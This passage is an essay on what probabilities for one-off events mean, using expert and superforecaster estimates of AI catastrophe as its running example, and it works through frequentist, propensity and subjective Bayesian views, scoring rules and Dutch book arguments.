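# Probabilities for one-off events and the weighing of expert opinion on advanced AI

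## What a probability for a one-off claim about AI would be

People often give probabilities to one-off events, such as a party winning the next election, a volcano erupting before 2030, or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turning out to be benign. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about what such numbers mean, and some hold that they mean nothing. The disagreement has become practical with AI, because researchers, policymakers and heads of companies now quote percentages for the chance that the technology will end in disaster, ranging from about zero to near certainty. Anyone who wants to use these percentages has to decide how to interpret them and whose to trust.

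The textbook case of a probability is a draw from an urn. If someone repeatedly draws a ball blind from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones, putting it back and shaking the urn each time, the share of red settles near 10%, and anyone who doubts the figure can keep drawing. A one-off claim is about an event that doesn't come from a process people can repeat under similar conditions. "Advanced AI will be benign" is such a claim, because the world will go through the arrival of advanced AI only once, under conditions nobody can recreate. Ordinary speech uses the language of probability for both kinds of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* includes among its everyday examples the probability that a radium atom decays within a year (roughly 0.0004, with plenty of similar atoms to observe) and the remark that the Democrats will probably win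 the next election.

### Making the claim precise

As it stands, the claim about AI has no probability under any theory of probability, because nobody could say which futures would make it true. Someone first has to define "advanced" and "benign" and set a date.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) specified "advanced" with the term "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that, unaided, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told the 2,778 researchers who took their survey to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The date matters because humanity is bound to die out at some point. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives this as one reason to reject the proposal that an existential catastrophe is simply the extinction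 of the human species. Without a date or a named cause, the claim "humanity will go extinct" is close to certain and provides no information about AI.

Most of the work has gone into "benign", or rather into its opposite. Three definitions of the bad outcome are in wide use:

- **Extinction.** AI kills everyone or brings the world's population below 5,000 by a stated year. The Forecasting Research Institute used this wording in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which 169 people forecast global risks.
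- **Catastrophe.** AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This wording comes from the same tournament.
- **Extinction or disempowerment.** AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is the wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey that Grace and colleagues wrote up.

The choice of definition alone changed forecasts by a factor of four to six in the tournament results that Rose Hadshar summarised with the Institute. About thirty AI experts gave a median of 12% for catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting contests, gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

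The three definitions overlap without forming a single scale of severity. A plague that kills a billion people, after which civilisation recovers, is a catastrophe but does not meet the AI Impacts wording. That wording would cover a world in which everybody lives comfortably but nobody will ever again have a say in where civilisation goes, even if nobody had died. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment for this reason, and point out that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. Some researchers also use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 experts judged the chance of "catastrophic" outcomes such as a million deaths or 100 billion US dollars in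 losses.

AI Impacts' survey team chose the broad wording to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an "existential catastrophe", the usual term for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people who quote a p(doom) often leave out the time frame and mean different things by "doom", so two such figures may not be comparable.

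Subtracting even a carefully defined p(doom) from one does not give the probability that AI will be benign. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The 2,704 answers were as follows.

| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
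| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

Going by the means, the probability of "not extremely bad" is 91%. If benign means "not bad", the figure drops to 73%, and if it means "good" it is 52%. All three are fair readings of the word. (The medians are no help here. They add up to only 75%, although every respondent's own answers had to add up to 100%.)

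There is a second gap, which has to do with whether advanced AI arrives at all. Write A for "advanced AI exists by the date in question" and D for "AI causes an existential catastrophe by then", and assume that D cannot happen without A. Then

P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A).

Suppose a person gives advanced AI a 50% chance of being built, and doom a 10% chance if it is. Her p(doom) is 5%, and the other 95% includes 50 percentage points for futures without advanced AI, whether they go well or badly. If she takes advanced AI for granted, her p(doom) is 10%. People quote both kinds of figure. In a follow-up to the tournament, superforecasters whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% gave 1% for extinction on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The corresponding figures for AI experts were 2% and 6%. The comparison is a little rough because the question that assumed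 human-level AI did not name AI as the cause of the extinction.

### Randomness, ignorance and credence

People can be uncertain about a claim even when it is precise. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) separates inherent randomness, which further study cannot reduce, from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The urn is an example of randomness, because a person can know exactly what is in it and still not know which ball comes next. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) describes a nearly pure case of lack of knowledge. Before American forces raided a compound in Pakistan in 2011, Barack Obama regarded it as "a 55/45 situation" whether Osama bin Laden was living there. Nothing about the matter was still random, and one good informant could have settled it.

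Uncertainty often combines ignorance and chance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die of which the player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Turning the die over would show the player the other three sides, but the roll would still be random. CSET argues that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI risk. That seems right, though chance probably matters too. There is presumably a fact about how hard it is to make a very capable system do what its designers intend, but nobody knows it yet. Which company builds such a system first, and who is in office at the time, seem to depend more on luck.

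A probability can describe either what a person should believe or a fact about the world. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* illustrates the difference with someone who knows that a coin is biased but not which way. One half is a reasonable measure of what she should believe about the next toss, because she has no reason to favour either side. But it is the only value she can rule out for the coin's actual chance of landing heads, since the coin is biased.

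A credence is a number that measures how strongly a person believes a claim, from 0 if she is certain it is false to 1 if she is certain it is true. People often choose a credence by looking for a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the event. A forecaster may say 30% for rain because it rained on about three in ten past days with similar weather. For advanced AI, the candidates include earlier general-purpose technologies, nuclear weapons, and the displacement of one species by a more capable one, and people disagree about which of them fits.

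Odds are sometimes more convenient than probabilities because they make differences near zero easier to see. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The tournament medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are less than three percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of eight. Adding the same number of percentage points to 50% raises the odds by only about a tenth. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50% and symmetrical around it. With natural logarithms, 10% becomes about −2.2 and 90% about +2.2.

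### Experts and superforecasters

Most of the numbers in later sections come from two groups, one of which is domain experts, people with professional knowledge of a question's subject. Each study's organizers decide who qualifies. AI Impacts counted anyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and Grace and colleagues say that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting where AI will go. The journal version of the survey paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament took forecasts about AI both from AI specialists and from people who study nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general, so an "expert forecast of AI risk" may come from someone who has never trained a model.

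Superforecasters have no special knowledge of the subject, but they have a proven record of accuracy in tournaments of short-term questions, mostly geopolitical and economic, such as whether a government will fall by June. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the main paper from the existential-risk tournament, calls the experts specialists and the superforecasters generalists. Neither group has a record on questions reaching to 2100, and Hadshar notes that nobody has yet tested superforecasters over such a span.

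### How to mark a forecast

Keeping a record of a forecaster's accuracy requires a way to score her forecasts, and a probability is harder to score than a yes or no. If she gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she was not exactly wrong.

One test of a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen across many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims they give 10% will come true. A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test unless it is 0% or 100%. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

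Scoring rules grade each forecast separately and also reward confidence in the right direction. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does.

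Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report their true credence. If a forecaster's credence is 10% and she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she reports 0% instead, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, and reporting 20% also gives 0.10. Any report other than her true credence worsens her expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared difference is not a proper scoring rule, because her expected score would be 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%, so she would do best by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

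The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the 10% forecast scores −ln 0.9, about 0.11, if the event doesn't happen, and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if it does. Again, lower is better.

The two rules mostly rank forecasters the same way when probabilities are middling. They can differ sharply over rare events, which are the subject of much of the argument about AI. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% (one in a million) and the AI experts' was 0.02% (one in 5,000). If the extinction occurred, the Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.999998 and 0.9996, while the logarithmic scores would be 13.8 and 8.5. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

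If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Extinction questions can therefore be scored only when extinction has not happened, and the lowest forecast then always scores best. Partly for this reason, and partly because 2100 is far away, the tournament's organisers scored the longer-range questions by how well each participant predicted the other participants' forecasts.

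This arithmetic doesn't settle what the 10% measures. Frequentists define probability as how often an outcome occurs in a long run of similar trials, so in their view a one-off claim about AI has no probability. Subjective Bayesians define it as a person's degree of belief, which can be more or less reasonable even when the event is unique. Others accept degrees of belief but think the evidence about AI is too limited to support a single figure, and would give a range. Whose number to use is a separate question, which arises when, for example, an AI expert says 12% and a superforecaster says 2%.

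## The view that one-off events have no probability

The classic case against probabilities for one-off events comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed a frequency theory of probability from 1919 onwards. In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he limited the theory to "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance or the traits of a large population. He knew that people use the word "probable" far more widely, for example when they ask how probable it is that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. He refused to apply the mathematics to that question because it concerns an isolated fact that belongs to no series of repeated observations. He compared "probable" to "energy", whose everyday meaning also differs from the physicist's definition, without any harm to physics. So he didn't object to people calling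 a one-off event probable, as long as they didn't put a number on it and calculate.

### Probability as a limiting frequency

Von Mises built his definition on what he called a *kollektiv*, an endless sequence of observations, each with a definite result, that meets two conditions. One is that the relative frequency of each result settles down. If a result A turns up n(A) times in the first n observations, then

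P(A) = the limit of n(A)/n as n grows without end.

The other condition is randomness. The limit must stay the same in any part of the sequence picked out by a rule that uses only positions and earlier results. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has a limiting frequency of one half for each digit, but it isn't a kollektiv, because a gambler who bet on 1 at every even position would never lose. Von Mises took the failure of gambling systems in casinos as evidence that games of chance meet the condition.

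Critics pointed out early on that no real sequence is endless. He replied that no real straight line is endless either, yet geometry needs infinite lines to define "parallel".

The statistician Von Bing Yap points out in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now* that the ordinary rules of probability can be proved from the definition, which is an advantage. If 10% of draws are red and 20% are blue, then by counting, 30% are red or blue. Someone who defines probability as a degree of belief has to demand that beliefs obey the same rules, and people's beliefs often don't. Yap also dislikes the textbook phrase "assigning" a probability, because he thinks that in most important applications we measure a probability, as we measure the length of a pipe.

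### One man, several death rates

In his book *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises used the example of Mr. X, a forty-year-old man who has bought life insurance. The fraction of insured men in his group who died within the year was 0.011. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X therefore has a probability of 0.011 of dying. That figure is the death rate of the group, and Mr. X also belongs to other groups, whose death rates may differ.

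Suppose Mr. X smokes, runs regularly and works as a roofer. In the table below, the 1.1% comes from von Mises, and the other figures are invented to show the problem.

| Group to which Mr. X belongs | Men | Deaths in the year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured men aged forty | 100,000 | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| Those who smoke | 30,000 | 600 | 2.0% |
| Those who run | 20,000 | 120 | 0.6% |
| Those who smoke and run | 3,000 | 36 | 1.2% |
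| Those who smoke, run and work as roofers | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

All five rates are correct, and they differ by a factor of four. This is the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use.

The narrowest class uses the most information about Mr. X, but the narrowest one in the table has only forty men in it, and one death more or fewer would have moved the rate to 5% or to zero. There is also no reason to stop at roofers. Von Mises wrote that the narrowing has no end, and that it finally leaves "this individual alone". In a class of one, the death rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the year is over. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, noticed a related paradox. If the men in a group were alike in every respect and lived in identical circumstances,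 they would all die together or all survive, and there would be no probability left to measure.

A post on the blog Academic Logbook, *von Mises* (2014), objects that this last step doesn't follow, because a class with one living member still has a definition, and one can imagine applying it to an endless series of people who fit it. The only obstacle is a shortage of data. The objection is a good one, because von Mises himself idealised when he needed infinite sequences. A frequentist could likewise imagine an endless series of worlds like ours, each of which builds advanced AI once, and define the probability of a benign outcome as the proportion of worlds in which the AI turns out benign. But nobody can observe even one such world to the end, and the proportion would depend on which features of our world the imagined ones had to share. The probability would be defined, but nobody could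 find it by the methods that made frequencies attractive.

### Knight and Keynes on what cannot be calculated

Knight came to the question from business. He wanted to explain why firms make profits at all, and his answer was that some of the hazards they face cannot be turned into a known cost. He distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability:

- **Calculation.** Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out the chance of a six without throwing it.
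- **Statistics.** Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but an insurer can count fires among similar buildings.
- **Estimates.** A manufacturer who is deciding whether to enlarge his factory has neither a calculation nor a table of similar cases. He forms an opinion, and perhaps a further opinion about how far to trust it.

In Knight's terms, the manufacturer faces *uncertainty*, while the gambler and the insurer face *risk*, which they can measure. Risk does no harm to a large enough business. A champagne producer, for example, loses a nearly constant share of its bottles to bursting, so it adds the loss to the price. A business cannot deal with uncertainty in this way, because the situation is too close to unique to be grouped with similar ones. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer's judgement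 is correct.

Advanced AI looks like a clear case of uncertainty in this sense, but people who borrow Knight's distinction tend to leave out his qualifications. Knight held that nothing is absolutely unique, so the difference between statistics and estimates is one of degree. He also insisted that people do make probability judgements about unique cases and act on them. When only a single case is at stake, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. Knight thought that few decisions are isolated in this way, since a loss in one venture can be made up in another. The exception he named was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Risking an existential catastrophe would be the same kind of exception for humanity, so by Knight's reasoning the distinction makes little practical difference to that decision.

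Knight also suggested a way to find a frequency where there seemed to be none. Instead of grouping similar factories, one can group the same manufacturer's past judgements and count how often he was right. Forecasting tournaments now do this systematically, and a strict frequentist has no reason to object, because a forecaster's calibration is measured over a series of forecasts. But calibration describes the forecaster, not the next event she forecasts. The reference class problem also returns, because her record of forecasting elections a month ahead may be a poor guide to her judgement of AI in 2100.

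*The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), an article defending his book on economics, is blunter about the limits of calculation. Keynes was not a frequentist; he had earlier treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and held that this relation often has no numerical value. The article ranks examples by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The most uncertain are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970. Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, and that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability.

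Two of his examples, the invention and the future place of a social class, resemble the question about AI. Keynes thought people still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. One way they do this, he wrote, is to fall back on the judgement of the majority, in the hope that others are better informed. He regarded the result as merely a convention. If each person is trying to copy the rest, the average contains little information, and it can change suddenly and violently. This is also a concern when averaging experts' probabilities for AI, because experts read one another too.

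A reader could accept everything Keynes said about calculation and still use numbers. He denied that there is a scientific basis for a probability of war in Europe, but he didn't show that in 1937, two years before the war began, the opinion that war was very likely and the opinion that it was nearly impossible were equally good.

### The Popperian objection

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, his co-host on the podcast *Increments*, reject probabilities such as p(doom) without relying on von Mises. Masrani's research is in Bayesian statistics, and he writes "I ain't no frequentist!" in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of letters about decision-making. He accepts any probability constrained by measured or simulated data, but rejects numbers that rest on neither because they measure only how confident the speaker feels.

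His target is a passage in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord takes as his starting point what he sees as the prevailing opinion among experts, which gives AI roughly even odds of outperforming humans at almost every task within a hundred years. Masrani imagines answering that he too is an expert, has read the literature, and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler then offers a figure more than a thousand times higher than Ord's. Nobody in this exchange has learned anything, Masrani says, because everyone has given a number where they should have given an argument. (The heckler's figure is over 100%, so the rules of probability do exclude it. But they exclude neither Ord's nor Masrani's.)

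This view draws on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. A bare credence gives a critic nothing to refute, but a critic can test the claim that "AI will probably be dangerous because its designers cannot check what goals it has learned" by looking for ways to check. In their show notes to *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Masrani and Chugg quote the forecaster Michael Story on the same point. Someone worried about a new disease wants to know how the virus is likely to spread and what would stop it, and a percentage for future case numbers doesn't tell them. The hosts also complain that "50%" can mean either that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose defence of such probabilities they were answering, sees no harm in that, since listeners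 can ask how much evidence is behind the number.

Masrani's alternative for making decisions is to think up possible actions, criticise each as severely as possible, invent new ones, and repeat until only one survives. When a friend asked him whether to quit his job, Masrani responded by asking whether the friend could go part-time or take leave, rather than by comparing the expected values of quitting and staying. He also thinks people can reject the numbers without ignoring AI. Masrani writes that he once favoured doing nothing about unaligned AI, but that other people's criticism changed his mind.

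Masrani and Chugg also draw on an argument that Popper published in *The Poverty of Historicism* in the 1950s. It runs roughly like this:

1. The course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods what people will only discover later, because anyone who could do so would already have made the discovery.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on such discoveries.

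Whether advanced AI will be benign plausibly depends on discoveries about how to build and control it, so the argument applies directly. It is sound about the content of a discovery, but people can forecast whether a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. Drug companies budget on the assumption that a certain share of their candidate drugs will succeed, without knowing which. Their estimate rests on a long record of earlier trials, which Masrani would count as data, and AI has no comparable record. The argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust precise long-range forecasts about AI, including confident forecasts that all will be well, but it doesn't show that every such forecast is meaningless.

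The complaint about arguments seems stronger, because a percentage without reasons contributes little to a debate. But people can give both a percentage and reasons, and a decision-maker often can't work out from criticism alone how much to spend on guarding against a danger that neither side has been able to rule out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a separate objection, that governments should not base policy on these forecasts, whatever the numbers mean.

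### Every toss is a single toss

The view that one-off events have no probability implies that the next coin toss has none either, which its supporters usually don't want, because every toss is also a one-off event. A toss at ten o'clock differs from one at eleven in countless ways, such as the exact force of the thumb, and the two count as repetitions only because someone has decided that the differences don't matter.

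Von Mises accepted this. In his theory the probability of one half belongs to the series, and a single toss has that value only as a member of it. But a gambler offered a bet on the next toss, who will never play again, wants to know how to treat that toss. A patient deciding on an operation is in the same position. The philosophy paper *The propensity theory* (2007) starts from the observation that probability matters because it helps people decide, and that decisions concern single cases. A frequentist can sensibly advise the gambler to use the frequency in the series, but the frequentist definition alone doesn't explain why a fact about other tosses should guide a bet on this one.

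The coin therefore differs from advanced AI in the evidence available. Millions of earlier tosses closely resemble one another, and nobody has found a way to sort them that changes the frequency. For advanced AI, there are few past cases, and people disagree about which are similar. The difference is large but one of degree, and the evidence about Mr. X falls somewhere between the two.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism. The classical theory defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so the answer depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical theory, it depends on which evidence one counts. Someone who treats probability as belief can avoid the problem by allowing any credence consistent with the person's other credences, but Hájek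 objected that probability then can't guide anyone. If the theory also requires people to match their credences to known frequencies, they must again choose which frequencies to use. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. Mr. X has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no unconditional chance of dying.

If Hájek is right, frequentism has the problem too, so the problem is no reason to prefer the frequentist's refusal to assign probabilities to one-off events. The problem does mean that anyone who quotes a probability for benign AI should be able to say what they are taking as given.

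### Popper's propensities

Popper wanted single events to have objective probabilities. He had been a frequentist but changed his mind in the 1950s, partly because quantum physics seems to give chances to individual particles. One of his arguments used a very long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die inserted. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still one quarter. Yet everyone would say that the chance of a six on each throw of the fair die is one sixth, although those throws are too few to have a limiting frequency of their own.

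A frequentist can answer that the two dice belong in separate series because the conditions that produce the throws are different. Popper replied that the probability then depends on those conditions, which can be present for a single throw. He called such probabilities propensities. *Karl Popper’s Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (Rosenthal, 2006) describes them as tendencies of an experimental arrangement to produce certain outcomes. A fair die in a shaken cup has a tendency of one sixth to land on six, even if it is thrown only once.

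The best-known objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is about conditional probabilities that run backwards in time. Suppose that a factory's old production line makes 30% of its light bulbs, and 10% of those are faulty. The new line makes the other 70%, and 1% of those are faulty. The share of all bulbs that are faulty is

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037.

By the ordinary rules, the probability that a faulty bulb came from the old line is 0.03/0.037, or about 81%. We can easily understand the 10% as the old line's tendency to turn out bad bulbs. But the 81% can't be a tendency of the faulty bulb to have come from the old line, because the bulb was made on one line or the other before anyone tested it, and nothing about it now can influence which. The rules of probability therefore require a number where there is no propensity, so not all probabilities can be propensities.

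Supporters can restrict propensities to forward-looking cases, or repair the theory. *The propensity theory* claims to solve both this problem and the reference class problem by restating the theory using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of cause and effect. Humphreys's objection doesn't directly affect the question of whether advanced AI will be benign, because that question looks forward, but it does affect much of the reasoning people use to answer it. For example, developers reason backwards, as with the bulb, when a system passes a safety test and they ask how likely it is that its training gave it safe goals.

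For AI, the greater difficulty is finding out what the propensity is. Physicists can calculate the chance that a radium atom will decay and check it against other atoms. The arrangement that will produce advanced AI is the whole present state of the world, including its companies, governments and half-finished research. No theory gives the tendencies of that arrangement, and nobody can run it twice. If the world is deterministic, the propensity may already be 0 or 1. Even if it is in between, a person who says 10% can only be estimating it, and that estimate is a credence.

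## The view that probability measures belief

If nobody can measure the world's tendency to produce benign AI, a person who says 10% is reporting her own credence. Strict subjective Bayesians hold that every probability is only a degree of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at this view independently. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, Ramsey defined probability as degree of belief in a 1926 essay, published posthumously in 1931, and de Finetti gave a similar definition in lectures in Paris in 1935, published in 1937 as *La prévision*.

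De Finetti was the more radical of the two. His best-known sentence, "Probability does not exist", gave a Bayesian Spectacles blog post about the preface to his 1974 textbook its title, *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*. He meant that probability doesn't exist outside people's minds, and he was happy for people to keep using it.

### Belief as a price

De Finetti used betting to turn a feeling of confidence into a number. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if advanced AI is benign and nothing if it isn't. A person's credence in "benign" is the price at which she would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket. If that price is 30 cents, her credence is 0.3. She has to accept either side of the bet, so she has no reason to name a price that is too high or too low.

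The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why real bets measure belief poorly. People can bluff. Placing a bet can also change the probability of the event, since someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping well might lie awake worrying about it. And a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had noticed that people don't bother to think about small sums. Later writers therefore define credence by the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she ever places it.

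Ramsey also found a way to do without money. He began with an event that a person gives a probability of one half and doesn't otherwise care about, such as a coin toss, and used it to build a scale of how much she values different outcomes. Suppose she gives 100 to a future with benign AI and 0 to a future with harmful AI. An outcome she finds exactly as attractive as a coin toss between those two futures gets 50. If she finds a future without advanced AI exactly as attractive as a coin toss between the 50 and the 100, it gets 75. Now suppose she is also indifferent between a future without advanced AI (A) and going ahead and building it, which leads to B if the AI is benign and to C if it isn't. Writing u for the values on her scale, her credence in "benign" is

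(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)) = (75 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.75.

On this account every decision is a kind of bet, and people's choices reveal their credences. Ramsey moved further away from psychology in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript to his essay written in 1929. There he read the rules of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to get the best average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

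### The sure-loss argument

The betting definition allows a person to have inconsistent credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in "benign" and 0.5 in "not benign", perhaps because she thought about the two questions on different days. She will then sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AI is benign and, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it isn't. A buyer takes both and gives her 80 cents. Exactly one ticket will win, so she must pay out $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not AI is benign.

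If her credences had added up to more than 1, say 0.6 and 0.6, the other party would sell her both tickets for $1.20, and she would collect only $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is provably open to one. Credences that obey the rules are called *coherent*, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who has them. The argument needs this result too, because it would have no force if everybody were open to a sure loss.

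Selling both tickets amounts to promising to pay $1 for certain, and she has valued that promise at 80 cents. This inconsistency matters more than the threat of losing 20 cents, since few people will ever have the chance to bet on the fate of humanity. Ramsey objected that such a person's choices would depend on how someone worded the options.

The argument assumes, though, that she would buy or sell each ticket at the same price. If 30 and 50 cents are only the most she would pay, she could buy both tickets for 80 cents and make a sure profit of 20 cents. People who prefer to give a range of probabilities reject this assumption.

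### The accuracy argument

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that does not involve betting. It treats credences as attempts to get close to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. M-Phi (2013), a blog on mathematical philosophy, presents the argument using the squared error of the Brier score, summed over all the claims a person has an opinion on.

| Credence in "benign" and "not benign" | Total error if AI is benign | Total error if it isn't |
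|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |

The person with 0.3 and 0.5 can therefore see, without knowing anything about AI, that 0.4 and 0.6 would bring her closer to the truth in either case. If we plot the two credences as a point on a graph, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line where they add up to 1, and the two possible truths are the ends of that line. When she moves from (0.3, 0.5) to the nearest point on the line, Pythagoras's theorem shows that her squared distance from each end falls by the same amount, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. From a point already on the line, any move that brings her closer to one end takes her further from the other.

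The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* contrasts this argument, which appeals only to what makes a belief a good belief, with the one about bets. But the argument depends on how one measures error. With unsquared differences, both pairs have a total error of 1.2 if AI is benign and 0.8 if it isn't, so moving from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't reduce her error. Philosophers now usually restrict the argument to proper scoring rules, which exclude the unsquared difference. This restriction is an extra assumption, though a reasonable one, because a forecaster scored by unsquared differences does best by lying.

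Like the argument about bets, the accuracy argument shows that she shouldn't hold credences of 0.3 and 0.5 together, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose she had good evidence for the 0.3 and had been careless about the 0.5. She should then move to 0.3 and 0.7. Yet that pair has a total error of 0.98 if AI is benign, which is worse than the 0.74 she started with, so the accuracy argument can't justify choosing it over her old credences. The philosopher Christopher Meacham is among those who doubt that accuracy alone can justify rules about following the evidence.

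### How beliefs lead back to frequencies

A frequentist will ask how the view that probability is only belief accounts for coin tosses and death rates. De Finetti's answer uses a property called exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of events are exchangeable if they don't depend on the order of the outcomes. For a coin, she gives the sequence HHTTHTH the same probability as HTHHTHT or any other sequence with four heads and three tails.

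This is a weaker assumption than independence. If she regards every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then in two tosses she gives a probability of 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If it lands heads, her credence in heads on the next toss rises to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, it is 76/102, or about 75%. Her credence has moved close to the observed frequency without her having to assume that the coin has an objective probability.

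De Finetti proved that this happens in general. A person with exchangeable credences about an endless series of tosses must be certain that the share of heads will approach some limit. If she learned the limit, she would use it as her credence for each toss and treat the tosses as independent. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as a mixture of coin-tossing experiments. The person reasons as if someone had pulled a coin from a bag of coins with different biases and was tossing it repeatedly.

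The theorem therefore recovers much of what von Mises wanted, but with a weaker assumption. The Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid explains why in *On Individual Risk* (2014), using an example about students. A frequentist who wants to apply a failure rate to one student has to assume that the students are alike in every relevant way, which they aren't. A subjectivist only needs to have no information that distinguishes the clever students from the rest. But if she then learns that a student named Karl is unusually bright, she can no longer use the overall failure rate as her credence that Karl will fail.

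Almost everybody knows too much to apply the theorem to advanced AI. A person could use the share of earlier general-purpose technologies that turned out well, but only if she treated AI as exchangeable with them. She knows that steam engines didn't write software or make plans, and once that difference seems relevant to her, she can no longer get a probability from the theorem.

### Checking beliefs about unlike events

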